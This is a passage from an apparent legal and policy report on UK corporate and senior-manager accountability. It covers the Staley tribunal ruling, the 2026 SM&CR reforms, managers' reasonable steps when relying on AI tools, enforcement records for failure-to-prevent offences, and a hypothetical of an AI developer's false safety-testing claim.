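In 2023 the FCA decided to fine Staley £1,812,800 and ban him from senior posts in finance. He took the case to the Upper Tribunal and argued, among other things, that the relationship had been professional rather than personal. In June 2025 the tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine to £1,107,306.92, because Barclays had since withheld deferred shares that the FCA had counted as part of his income.

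The tribunal decided whether Staley himself had acted with integrity, not whether he had taken reasonable steps to prevent a breach by Barclays. It agreed with the FCA that he had been reckless, meaning that he knew the letter might mislead the FCA and unreasonably took that risk. It also found that he had broken the rules requiring people to be open with regulators and requiring senior managers to disclose what regulators would expect to know.

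This made the case easier to prove than fraud, because the FCA did not have to show that Staley intended a gain or a loss. But the FCA still had to prove what was in his mind. If he had been convinced that the letter was accurate and complete, he would not have been reckless. The emails mattered because they showed what he knew when he approved the letter.

Abarca's case shows that a regulator can penalise a manager for trusting an assurance without checking it. A regulator can also penalise a manager who sees that a statement may mislead and lets it go out, as Staley's case shows, even if colleagues wrote the statement and believed it.

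### The 2026 reforms

Banks and other firms have long complained that the regime involves too much administration. The government and both regulators are working to halve that burden in two phases.

The first phase required no new Act. Most of the changes in the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) took effect on 24 April 2026, and improvements to reporting followed on 10 July. Firms now have up to six months to send the regulators an updated statement of responsibilities. They also have more time to fill unexpected vacancies. A stand-in can do a senior job for 12 weeks without approval, and the firm now only has to apply for a successor's approval within that time. Previously, the regulator had to approve the successor before the 12 weeks ended.

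The duty of responsibility does not apply to a stand-in who is covering a senior manager's job without a regulator's approval, because sections 66A and 66B define a senior manager as someone with that approval. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) partly fills this gap by applying the conduct rules for senior managers to stand-ins. Those rules include their own requirement to take reasonable steps.

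The second phase depends on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. It was still before Parliament in early November, when Salem and Borley (2026), in *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA*, discussed its likely effects. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, the Bill would:

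- let regulators choose some senior posts for which a firm only has to notify them of an appointment
- shorten the deadline for deciding the remaining applications from three months to two
- remove the certification regime and the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from the 2000 Act, so that the regulators could decide what to require in their own rules.

On 22 October 2026 the FCA and PRA published proposals for using these powers. The proposals would end formal certification for about 139,000 people, but firms would still have to check that their staff are suitable. The FCA estimates that firms would save £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what the regime costs them, as EconoTimes reported. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the changes could take effect in the second half of that year if Parliament passes the Bill.

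Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that letting firms notify regulators of appointments could allow unsuitable people into senior posts. The FCA accepts that less oversight could leave regulators with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. It regards senior managers' accountability as one of the safeguards, so more would depend on penalties after something had gone wrong.

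The reforms would leave the three-part test unchanged. The Treasury's consultation response, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), says that managers appointed by notification would have to meet the same requirements as those with approval, and the regulators' October proposals confirm that these include the duty of responsibility. The regulator would still have to prove its case, but without needing to show intent.

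However, the second part of the test could become harder to prove. Regulators use statements of responsibilities as evidence of who was in charge of an activity, and some respondents to the Treasury warned that weaker requirements could make this less clear. The PRA can look beyond the statements to how a firm really worked, but regulators struggled to establish that before 2016.

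## What are reasonable steps when the manager relies on an AI system?

Senior managers in finance are increasingly accountable for work that AI systems do, such as assessing loan applications, insurance claims and complaints. Their duty to take reasonable steps covers this work, but it is hard to say which steps are reasonable when nobody at the firm can fully explain how a system reaches its decisions.

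During 2026, MPs, regulators and lawyers all tried to answer that question for managers who use AI systems, often bought by their firms, but do not develop them. These managers' experience shows how specific regulators can make the duty for this technology, though a developer's managers would know much more about a system and have more control over it.

### The Treasury Committee's report

The UK has no rules specifically about AI in finance. The FCA relies on general rules, mainly the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. MPs on the Treasury Committee examined this approach in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January. *Regulators and govt are ‘not doing enough’ to manage AI risks* (Sagar, 2026) reports the committee's finding that 75% of UK financial firms were using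 AI while the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury took a "wait-and-see approach".

Many witnesses complained that regulators had not made clear what they expected of senior managers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes evidence to the Committee that some managers struggled to assess the risks to consumers because AI tools were complex and opaque. Fear of personal liability may also have discouraged some firms from using AI.

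The FCA thinks it reasonable to expect managers to have some understanding of the AI systems they are accountable for, according to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). Some in the industry argued that it was unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they did not fully understand. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) reports that the FCA also does not accept a firm's inability to explain its system as an excuse for breaking the rules.

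The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because "understanding" can mean two things. A head of claims cannot trace how a language model arrived at a refusal, but she cannot trace how a human claims handler's brain did either. She can find out how often each wrongly refuses a claim and which customers are harmed. It is fair to require managers to understand errors in this way, even if nobody can trace how each decision was reached.

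The Committee asked the FCA for comprehensive, practical guidance before the end of 2026. It wanted the FCA to explain what the consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI, and what "level of assurance" it expects from senior managers. That phrase presumably means how sure managers must be that a system works before they rely on it. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) described this part of the guidance as covering how much managers need to understand the systems they oversee.

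The industry was divided on this. Brusnahan reported in *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach* that the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, asked for clearer definitions of "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight". The law firm Linklaters warned that firms would in effect have to treat any new guidelines as rules, on top of the many they already follow.

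### Which manager is responsible?

Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* reports that the FCA had earlier consulted on whether to require firms to make a particular senior manager responsible for AI. By the time of the Committee's inquiry, both regulators had decided against creating a new senior post for AI, so firms have to allocate the responsibility themselves.

The obvious candidates for responsibility for an AI system are the chief operations officer, who usually runs the technology, and the chief risk officer, who oversees the firm's controls. Addleshaw Goddard doubts that other managers could avoid responsibility by pointing to these two. If an insurer uses an AI tool to decide claims, the head of claims is still responsible for treating claimants properly, and the duty to take reasonable steps may apply to all three managers.

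Dividing responsibility for AI among managers suits a technology that firms use in many departments, since a head of AI could hardly know what a fair outcome looks like in each. The drawback is that each manager may assume that another has checked the system. The firm's responsibilities map should prevent this, but only if it records who approves a tool, who monitors it and who can switch it off.

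### The Mills Review

A week after the Committee reported, the FCA launched a review of AI in retail finance, led by Sheldon Mills. Its report, published on 6 July 2026, makes seven recommendations and leaves the senior managers regime as it is. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, none of the firms consulted argued for changing the accountability model, although many were considering how to keep complying with it as their use of AI grew.

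That is weaker evidence for the regime than it seems, because firms that feared new AI rules had good reason to support the existing ones. Mills's own argument is better. He suggested that a firm in a "technological arms race" might put growth above everything else and treat regulatory fines as another expense. Personal accountability makes this harder, because the managers who decide to take the risk can lose their own money and careers.

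Mills recommended that the FCA explain how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps as AI systems become more autonomous. The review describes a spectrum that runs from people doing the work with some help from AI to people setting limits, granting permissions and watching the results. Mills doubted that full autonomy would fit the current regulatory framework.

The review also expects firms to allow more automation for tasks that are routine or easy to reverse, and to apply stronger controls where a decision is important or involves a lot of money. Firms would have to choose whether a person approves each action beforehand, supervises the process or reviews only unusual cases. For example, an insurer might let a tool pay small claims automatically but require a person to confirm every refusal of a life insurance claim. A manager who had made and recorded such choices could show the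 record to a regulator as evidence of the steps taken.

### The October examples

The FCA published its examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026, within the Committee's deadline. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on discussions with the industry, the regulator's supervision of firms and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems with its support. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (keeping services running when something fails).

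The FCA's specific concerns include "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). The PRA had already fined Carlos Abarca of TSB for trusting a supplier's assurance too easily. A manager who approves an AI tool based on the seller's own test results could face the same criticism.

Cormac Bradley, an actuary at the consultancy Broadstone, concluded from the examples that insurers need different controls for different uses of AI. He said in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass* that these controls matter most where AI informs decisions with significant financial consequences for customers, which is consistent with Mills's approach.

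Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and to be ready to prove they meet the FCA's expectations. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expected the FCA to follow up with supervision and enforcement over failings it had found at more than 200 firms.

On 24 November the FCA also set out its position on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported the FCA's reminder that firms using such agents, and their senior managers, keep their regulatory obligations. Managers therefore cannot shift the blame to an agent, but the reminder does not specify how closely they should watch one.

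### Systems that change after approval

A manager who approves a conventional computer system can have it tested thoroughly and then rely on the results until someone alters it. The Mills Review explains why this is not enough for AI. Models can become less reliable over time (drift). They can give plausible but wrong answers, and can answer similar questions differently, so it may be hard to reconstruct what happened and why. Many firms also depend on the same few providers, whose models they do not control.

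Suppose an insurer tests a claims tool in January and it does well. In March the supplier replaces the underlying model, and in October a storm brings in thousands of claims for a kind of damage that was rare in the test. The January results came from a different model working on different claims. The head of claims may have acted reasonably in January and still be in breach by November if she has not checked the tool since.

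Mills concluded that firms need to check a system before launch and keep monitoring it, with controls throughout its life. Banks must already follow the PRA's principles on managing model risk, but Addleshaw Goddard points out that these principles predate the widespread use of generative AI and do not address all of its risks.

Checking the supplier is harder. Addleshaw Goddard thinks investigating a proprietary "black box" in detail may sometimes be unrealistic, however much a firm spends on experts. Mills recommended that the FCA develop its own ability to evaluate models instead of relying solely on what firms and providers tell it, which suggests that the regulator has a similar problem. A manager who cannot inspect a model can still check its decisions, restrict what it is allowed to decide, insist on notice of any update, or buy a different system.

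### A tool that fails one customer in twenty

Addleshaw Goddard tests the duty with a hypothetical. A senior manager approves an AI tool that makes decisions about customers. The tool has tested well and made decisions much faster in a pilot. Before the launch, advisers warn the manager that it may behave unexpectedly in some cases because of limitations in the technology that nobody can yet overcome. The manager's firm puts imperfect safeguards in place.

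The average decision time then falls from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the customer gets the same result as before, but sooner. In the other 5% the tool fails badly and customers suffer serious harm.

Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that this manager is not "personally culpable", a term from the FCA's guidance on its conduct rules. Under that guidance, it matters whether the conduct was deliberate and whether it fell below a reasonable standard. The manager meant well, relied on evidence, took advice and tried to reduce a known risk. The tool was limited by the technology of the time. If regulators punished every manager whose tool produced some bad results, few managers would approve one, and customers would still wait a month.

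The case against the manager starts with the warning, because the manager chose to launch the tool knowing that some customers might suffer. The 95% figure compares the tool with the old process, so in those cases customers got a faster decision but not a better one. If the firm handles 40,000 cases a year, 38,000 customers get a decision about four weeks sooner and 2,000 suffer serious harm. Many people would refuse that exchange, and a pilot that focused on speed would not have revealed it. The manager could also have kept a person in charge of the decisions that could do the most damage.

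Addleshaw Goddard concludes that the matter is "arguable" under the current regime. The hypothetical omits two facts that would probably settle it. One is whether the pilot gave any sign of a failure rate near 5%. Approving the tool for every customer looks unreasonable if it did, but is much easier to defend if the pilot was large, covered the same kinds of customer and found almost no failures.

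The manager's defence also depends on how long the failures continued. If 5% of decisions are bad, a reviewer who checks 100 at random has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one, if the reviewer can recognise it. With 40,000 cases a year, the firm makes at least that many decisions in a day. A manager who ordered such a check in the first week and then paused the tool would have a strong defence, with perhaps 40 customers harmed. A manager who approved the same tool on the same evidence but learned of the problem from complaints a year later would have a poor one.

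The duty is therefore more definite here than the word "arguable" suggests. Even if it is hard to judge whether the manager should have approved the tool, it is fairly clear that somebody should have been checking its decisions. These checks work because the firm can compare each decision with what a competent person would have decided. A manager would learn much less from them about failures that are very rare or that experts cannot recognise.

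### Rundle's criticism

David Rundle, a partner at the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, wrote in Investment Week (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 18 November 2026) that the October examples shed "little light on regulatory expectations". He also wrote that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability.

The examples do give managers some direction. Governance and accountability is one of their three subjects, and they include a warning about overreliance, which is a specific mistake a manager can avoid. A firm that compared its practices with the examples, as Latham & Watkins advises, would probably find things to improve.

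Comparing the examples with what the Committee requested strengthens Rundle's criticism. Examples of good practice may go beyond what the duty requires, and examples of poor practice fall short of it, so the required level of assurance lies somewhere between them. The manager in Addleshaw Goddard's hypothetical could learn from the examples not to trust the supplier's figures, and still not know whether a 1% failure rate in her own tests was low enough to go ahead.

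The FCA could hardly publish one acceptable failure rate for every use of AI, since wrongly refusing a mortgage matters far more than missorting an email. But regulators can still give answers to particular cases. Before the examples appeared, some members of TheCityUK, an industry group, saw value in non-binding examples based on scenarios, according to its *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*. Others wanted the FCA to clarify its rules only where evidence showed a clearly defined problem. Addleshaw Goddard's case would meet both requests, and an official answer to it would help managers more than another reminder that they remain responsible.

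## Have these rules been enforced, and have they changed conduct?

By the summer of 2026, no prosecutor was publicly known to have charged a company with failing to prevent fraud, or to have used the senior manager rule against one. The older offences of failing to prevent bribery and tax evasion have a longer record, as does the regime for senior managers in finance. That record includes some very large settlements but few trials, and hardly any rulings on what a company or manager should have done.

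| Rule | In force from | First publicised case against a company |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to prevent bribery | July 2011 | Late 2015: a settlement with Standard Bank and a guilty plea by Sweett Group |
| Failure to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion | September 2017 | August 2025: the charge against Bennett Verby |
| Senior manager rule | December 2023 for economic crimes, June 2026 for all offences | None by July 2026 |
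| Failure to prevent fraud | September 2025 | None by September 2026 |

### The two newest rules

On the first anniversary of the fraud offence, Clifford Chance reported that the offence had not featured in any publicised case. There may be undisclosed investigations. In reply to a freedom of information request, the Serious Fraud Office (2026) would neither confirm nor deny that it had opened any under section 199. It gave the same answer about the senior manager rule.

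Pinsent Masons' *Corporate criminal attribution for UK senior managers* (2026) reported in May that no company had yet been prosecuted under the 2023 Act's senior manager rule. In July, a note by the barristers' chambers Red Lion Chambers still found no case in the trial courts.

Each rule applies only to conduct after it took effect, and large fraud investigations take years, so the delay does not show that the rules have failed. Pinsent Masons' *UK businesses face higher risks under extension to corporate criminal liability rules* puts the gap between reform and enforcement under the Bribery Act at around five years, except where companies reported themselves. If the fraud offence follows the same pattern, its first cases will come in about 2030.

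The SFO's size also limits enforcement. In the year to March 2026, it had a budget of £107 million and about 40 criminal cases, according to HSF Kramer. That year it announced five new cases, charged ten suspects and concluded no deferred prosecution agreements.

The SFO's interim director, Graham McNulty, has called both new rules enforcement priorities. But at a Red Lion Chambers meeting in July 2026, an SFO lawyer and the barrister chairing it agreed that the senior manager rule would not be simple to use. Prosecutors will probably have to go through as much material to show that someone was a senior manager as they once did to identify a directing mind. The lawyers there did not expect a significant wave of prosecutions.

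Prosecutors can move faster against a small firm whose owner told the lies. HSF Kramer describes the case of AOG Technics, a British trader that supplied aircraft engine parts with false paperwork. The SFO began investigating in 2023. A director has since pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading, which prosecutors could charge without either new rule, and been sentenced to four years and eight months in prison.

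### Bribery: one jury verdict and many settlements

Only one jury is known to have ruled on a procedures defence, in the 2018 case of Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment firm with about 30 staff. Its former managing director had paid £10,000 in bribes to win office contracts worth £6 million. A new chief executive discovered this, stopped a further payment of £29,000 and went to the police.

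Skansen argued that its procedures were adequate for a small firm working in one open-plan office. It had general policies on honesty, checks on invoices and anti-bribery clauses in its contracts, but no policy or training specifically on bribery. The jury convicted the company, but the judge imposed no punishment because it was by then dormant, as Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2026* notes, and had no assets.

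Juries do not give reasons, so other companies can learn little from the verdict except that general statements about honesty may not be enough. They cannot tell which missing measure mattered most. The Crown Prosecution Service brought the case, and the SFO has never had to argue about adequate procedures before a jury.

Other companies have pleaded guilty or settled. Sweett Group, a construction consultancy, received a £2.25 million penalty in 2016 after the first conviction for failing to prevent bribery. The oil services company Petrofac admitted seven such offences in 2021 and had to pay £77 million.

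Most cases have ended in deferred prosecution agreements. According to an SFO lawyer at the Red Lion meeting, agreements over failure to prevent bribery have brought the Treasury more than £1 billion since 2015. Most of that money came from Rolls-Royce, which agreed to pay £497 million in 2017, and Airbus, which agreed to pay the UK €991 million in 2020. The total is therefore little evidence of how likely an ordinary company is to be caught.

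In a settlement, the company and the prosecutor agree a statement of facts, and a judge decides whether the agreement is fair and in the interests of justice. Nobody has to prove the underlying crime at a trial, so a company can pay for a crime that no court finds anyone committed. In 2017 a Tesco subsidiary agreed to pay £129 million over false accounting. The prosecution of three former executives then failed. The judge ruled that two of them had no case to answer, and the SFO offered no evidence against the third.

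The SFO has had other failures in court. New Law Journal's *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office* (2026) lists collapsed prosecutions connected with Serco, G4S, Unaoil and, in February 2026, London Mining.

In a failure-to-prevent-fraud case, a company that refuses to settle can make the prosecutor prove an individual's dishonesty to the criminal standard. Past settlements do not show how often prosecutors could do that.

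### Ultra Electronics

In the most recent settlement, which a judge approved on 1 May 2026, the British defence supplier Ultra Electronics agreed to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs, according to the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) in *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier*. Warlow's *SFO announces deferred prosecution agreement with Ultra Electronics* counts it as the SFO's 13th deferred prosecution agreement, while New Law Journal counts it as the 12th. The difference probably comes from two linked companies that settled together in 2021. The agreement was the SFO's first for five years, although the Crown Prosecution Service had reached a £585 million settlement with the gambling group Entain in 2023.

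The facts come from the judgment in *Serious Fraud Office v Ultra Electronics Holdings* (Hilliard, 2026). From late 2009, employees bidding for an airport technology contract in Oman, worth between £150 million and £200 million, discussed paying a "third man" who could win it for them. After winning the contract, the joint venture set up to carry it out paid about £1.3 million to a local consultancy. Ultra and the SFO agreed that one could infer that some or all of this money was meant for an official. In Algeria, agents were to receive large commissions for two further contracts, which Ultra did not win.

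Oman cancelled Ultra's contract in February 2015, and Ultra reported a £31.8 million loss on it in its 2014 accounts. The loss did not help Ultra's legal position, because the bribery offence depends on what the person paying the bribe intended to obtain.

Ultra accepted that its procedures had been inadequate, so the court did not have to decide what adequate procedures would have been. The SFO charged no individuals. Hilliard stressed that he had heard no evidence from any of them and made no findings against them, and some have denied involvement.

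The case took eight years. Ultra reported the Algerian allegations in March 2018, and the SFO invited it to negotiate in 2021. In July 2022, late in the talks, Ultra disclosed the events in Oman and said that its own investigation in 2015 had found no evidence of bribery there. The SFO did not accept Ultra's analysis and broke off the talks that November. They resumed only after a new owner, the private equity firm Advent, replaced the management and compliance team.

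In *SFO secures £15 million bribery settlement with UK defence company Ultra Electronics* (2026), Spotlight on Corruption welcomed the agreement but doubted it would deter anyone. The group argued that without action against individuals, a multinational can treat a penalty of this size as a cost of doing business. It pointed to the £276 million that the commodities company Glencore had to pay for bribery in 2022. The £10 million penalty equals less than a week of Ultra's sales in the years of the alleged bribery, when its annual revenue was between £651 million and £786 million.

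The penalty also fell on Advent, which bought Ultra years after the events without knowing about the Omani payments. It is therefore a poor punishment for the managers who were in charge, though it gives buyers a reason to investigate a company's past before buying it.

Trowers & Hamlins' *Early lessons from Ultra Electronics* (2026) treats the case as a guide to how prosecutors will use the failure to prevent fraud offence, and predicts that early cases will also end in settlements. That is plausible for companies that report themselves, but Ultra Electronics is a weaker guide to contested cases, where the company would dispute both the fraud and the quality of its procedures.

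A contested case may come soon. In April 2025 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) charged United Insurance Brokers with failing to prevent bribery in Ecuador between 2013 and 2016. According to the SFO's *UK insurance broker charged with failure to prevent bribery* (2025), the broker earned $6.2 million in commission on reinsurance for Ecuadorian state bodies and passed about $3 million to intermediaries in the United States, who allegedly bribed an official to obtain the contracts. MLex's *United Insurance Brokers faces June 2027 trial over Ecuadorian bribery claims* puts the trial more than eleven years after the alleged bribery ended.

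If the broker relies on its procedures as a defence, the judge will have to explain to the jury what "adequate" means. An appeal could then produce the authoritative ruling that companies have lacked since 2011.

### Tax evasion: one prosecution in eight years

The tax authority, HMRC, brought its first corporate prosecution for failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion in August 2025, almost eight years after the offence took effect. The defendant is Bennett Verby, an accountancy firm in Stockport, and the case concerns allegedly fraudulent claims for research and development tax credits. Mayer Brown's *Eye on economic crime* (2025) reports that six individuals, including a former director, also face charges, with a provisional trial date of 27 September 2027.

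The politician Margaret Hodge called the law a "paper tiger" in 2024. HMRC looked for cases but rejected most of those it found. By the end of 2025, it had rejected 126, had another 32 possible cases under review and 11 live investigations, and had made one decision to charge, according to ICAEW's *Tax news in brief* (2026). By July 2026, it had 13 investigations (White, 2026, *HMRC Investigating 13 Cos. For Failure To Prevent Tax Fraud*).

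HMRC has therefore rejected roughly three-quarters of the possible cases it has identified. The figures do not show why. Some of the companies may have had good procedures, which would count as a success for the law. In other cases HMRC may have been unable to prove that anyone evaded tax or helped someone else evade it.

### Few decisions on reasonable steps

Financial regulators have published few decisions that a senior manager failed to take reasonable steps. The clearest is the fine on Carlos Abarca, which no tribunal reviewed. The case against Jes Staley over the letter about Epstein concerned recklessness. Regulators had already fined Staley £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, which they treated as a lack of due skill, care and diligence.

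There have been few cases, so lawyers advising managers have to work mostly from the regulators' guidance. Managers may be taking more care because they know they are accountable, or regulators may still find it hard to prove that a particular manager should have done more. The number of penalties is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Rewards for reporting

Prosecutors rely heavily on companies to report their own crimes. In its *SFO Cooperation Guidance* (2025, updated 13 October 2026), the Serious Fraud Office promises to invite a company to negotiate a settlement if the company reports promptly and cooperates fully, unless there are exceptional circumstances. It may still invite a company that did not report if that company's cooperation is exemplary.

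The SFO does not expect a company to finish its own investigation before reporting. It aims to decide within six months of a report whether to investigate, and to complete negotiations within six months of the company agreeing to them. A report to another agency does not count unless the company tells the SFO at the same time or immediately afterwards.

These promises respond to a weakness. BCL Solicitors' *SFO Update* (2025) pointed out that companies might prefer to wait, hoping that the SFO lacked the resources to discover their misconduct. Nick Ephgrave, the SFO's director at the time, put the question "How lucky do you feel?" to such companies.

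The enforcement figures might lead a company to think it is unlikely to be punished. A company that reports itself may well pay a penalty it would have avoided by staying silent, unless someone else revealed the crime. A promise of leniency therefore works best when the company fears that an employee will report the crime first. The government seems to agree. Law360's *SFO Opens Direct Line To Speed Corporate Self-Reporting* reported in October 2026 that the government would press ahead with plans to pay whistleblowers. The same day, the SFO let companies' lawyers contact its head of legal services to discuss a possible report, without naming the client at first.

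### Studies of the effects

Fraud and bribery are hard to count because the people involved hide them. A rise in recorded cases can mean more crime or better detection, so researchers have mostly asked people about the rules or looked for indirect signs of their effects.

A House of Lords committee reviewed the Bribery Act in *The Bribery Act 2010: post-legislative scrutiny* (2019), taking written and oral evidence from lawyers, prosecutors, businesses and campaigners. The committee thought the Act was excellent and the failure-to-prevent offence particularly effective, because it gave people who run companies a reason to make their companies behave ethically. It was less happy with how long investigations took.

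The committee's witnesses knew the subject well, and their agreement is good evidence that companies adopted new policies and took legal advice. It is weaker evidence that companies paid fewer bribes, because many of the witnesses wrote, sold or enforced compliance programmes, and a company that still paid bribes would have been very unlikely to admit it to Parliament.

*Bribes and Firm Value* (2017), by the economist Stefan Zeume, compared British companies that did business in countries seen as corrupt with companies less exposed to such countries. The exposed companies lost value when the Act passed, as would be expected if it made bribery more costly, and they afterwards expanded less in those countries. These findings did not depend on what companies said about themselves.

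This suggests that investors and managers expected the Act to matter, years before the first penalty. But a fall in share price does not measure how many bribes companies pay. Companies that left corrupt markets may have withdrawn honest business along with the bribes, while competitors from other countries carried on. The Act also created new offences of paying and receiving bribes, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the failure-to-prevent offence.

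The main study for finance is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), which drew largely on surveys and interviews with regulated firms and the regulator's own supervisors. About 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individuals' behaviour.

Those firms were answering their own regulator, and few would want to say that accountability had made no difference. Managers may also have overrated their own improvement, even if they answered honestly. The evaluation had no comparison group of similar firms outside the regime, so it cannot separate the regime's effects from those of the tougher pay rules and record fines that banks faced in the same years. It suggests that managers paid more attention to who was responsible for what, but it cannot show how much misconduct they prevented.

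Early evidence on the fraud offence has the same limits. In June 2026 Pinsent Masons polled 322 people at its webinars on corporate crime. 83% said their organisation had assessed its risks under the 2023 Act, and 98% of that group thought the assessment needed more work. People who attend a law firm's webinar on a new offence are more likely than most to have prepared for it, so the share among all large organisations is probably lower than 83%.

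Better studies could measure what happened to customers instead of asking managers how they had changed. The fraud offence applies only to companies above a size threshold, so a researcher could compare upheld complaints about misleading sales in companies just above and just below it. The regime in finance reached banks in 2016 and most other firms several years later, which allows a similar comparison over time.

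### Compliance on paper

A defence based on procedures may encourage companies to adopt procedures that serve only to secure the defence. The American legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec made this argument in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). American law had begun to treat companies with compliance programmes more leniently, but Krawiec found little evidence that such programmes reduced misconduct. Courts and regulators cannot easily tell a sincere programme from one adopted for show, which is cheaper. Krawiec also pointed out that lawyers and consultants help to define what a good programme contains and earn money from making it elaborate.

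William Laufer's *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (1999) compares a compliance programme to insurance. A driver with full insurance may take less care, and so may a company that has bought enough compliance to protect itself. The company can also shift the blame to junior employees, who have signed a policy that their managers never expected them to follow. On this view, spending more on compliance could lead to more crime.

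The lift company could do this by making all its sales staff sign a declaration that their bids are accurate, then doubling their sales targets. It would have created evidence in its own favour while increasing the staff's temptation to lie.

Both scholars were writing about American law, where a good programme can reduce a company's punishment but is not a defence to the charge. British companies can win an acquittal with one, so they have even more to gain from a programme that merely looks good. But they have to prove that their procedures were reasonable, and the Skansen jury was not persuaded by general policies.

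British prosecutors have tried to answer this criticism by asking whether controls work. CMS notes that, under the SFO's guidance, having controls is not enough. Ultra must report to the SFO every year for three years to show that its programme is effective, and HSF Kramer's *Ultra Electronics DPA* concludes from the case that companies should fit their procedures to their particular risks.

Asking for such evidence does not make it easy to tell whether a control works, because a year without reported fraud may mean that there was none or that nobody noticed it. For example, Ultra's 2015 investigation into Oman, itself a control, found no evidence of bribery in events for which the company later accepted criminal responsibility.

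Companies could produce more convincing evidence by testing their controls on cases where the right answer is known. The lift company could put false claims into some draft bids and count how many its checker caught. It could also record how often the checker stopped a real bid and whether the sales manager then overruled the decision. A company with a cosmetic programme would find it hard to produce good results.

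## How would each rule treat a false safety claim by an AI developer?

Suppose a British AI developer with 700 staff and a turnover of £180 million sells its models to businesses and the public. The developer states on its website and in its bids for contracts that outside experts test every model before release for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Outside experts tested five of the seven models it has released, but the launch dates for the other two left no time for testing.

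An evaluation lead organises the tests with a team of 12. She reports to the head of safety, who reports to the chief executive. What the law makes of the false statement depends on what these people had in mind, so the case has four variants:

- **A.** The evaluation lead knows about the two untested models. She signs the statement anyway to win a £30 million contract with a British energy company.
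- **B.** The head of safety suspects that some models went out untested. He approves the statement for the same bid and avoids asking.
- **C.** The developer ran a weak internal check on the two models, and everyone sincerely believes that this counts as testing by outside experts.
- **D.** The statement was a promise to test every future model. The developer meant it at the time but later dropped it, and then released the two models.

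Two of the three rules already apply to the developer. The third would apply if Parliament required safety representations to be accurate and a regulator had approved the head of safety as the senior manager responsible for them. That manager would then face the same three-part test as a senior manager in finance.

| Variant | Failing to prevent fraud | Section 250 | Finance-style duty (hypothetical) |
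|---|---|---|---|
| A. The evaluation lead knows | Company guilty unless it proves reasonable procedures | Company probably not guilty, because she is probably too junior | Head of safety liable if he had no proper check on such statements |
| B. The head of safety suspects | Company guilty if his doubt and dishonesty can be proved, unless it proves reasonable procedures | Company guilty of fraud on the same proof, if he is a senior manager | Head of safety almost certainly liable |
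| C. Everyone believes it | Not guilty | Not guilty of fraud | Head of safety liable if a reasonable manager would have looked into the check |
| D. A sincere promise, later dropped | Not guilty, unless someone dishonestly went on using the promise | Not guilty of fraud, unless a senior manager did so | Depends on whether the rules require developers to correct old statements |

### Variant A: the evaluation lead knows

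The evaluation lead has committed fraud by false representation. She knew the statement was untrue, she wanted the £30 million for her employer, and ordinary people would call what she did dishonest. She is an employee and meant to benefit the company, so the company is guilty of failing to prevent fraud unless it can prove its defence.

Under section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, that defence concerns procedures designed to stop staff committing fraud. A developer could have the best model testing in the industry and still fail to prove the defence if nobody checked what its staff told customers about the testing. Here, someone outside the bid team could easily have compared the seven release dates with the dates on the outside experts' reports and found that two reports were missing. If the evaluation lead had forged those two reports, the company would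 have a much stronger defence.

Section 250 probably does not apply. The evaluation lead runs a team of 12 and reports to a manager below the chief executive, so it would be hard to show that she plays a significant role in managing a substantial part of the business. If the chief executive had signed the bid instead, trusting her false assurance, section 250 would still not apply, because only the evaluation lead would have been dishonest.

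Under a finance-style duty, the regulator would ask whether the head of safety had arranged for someone to check such statements. It would not need to consider whether the employee was honest. The head of safety could be penalised even if she had deceived him, but forged reports would help his case as much as the company's.

### Variant B: the head of safety suspects

One of the outside experts has complained to the head of safety that she received a model a week after its launch. He does not reply or open the folder of test reports. He then approves the statement for the bid.

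He arguably committed fraud if he really doubted the statement, was dishonest and wanted the contract. The unopened folder is evidence that he had doubts. But he could say that he thought the complaint was a mix-up over dates and forgot about it, and a jury that thought this might be true would have to acquit him.

His approval of the statement also matters. If the sales team had used the statement without consulting him and he had kept quiet, he would be guilty only if he had a legal duty to speak up or had helped or encouraged them.

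Once the prosecutor has proved that the head of safety committed fraud, the company can be convicted by either route. Section 250 is the simpler route if he counts as a senior manager, because the company's procedures are then no defence. To defend itself against a charge of failing to prevent fraud, the company would have to show that it had reasonable controls on him, such as an auditor who reported to the board.

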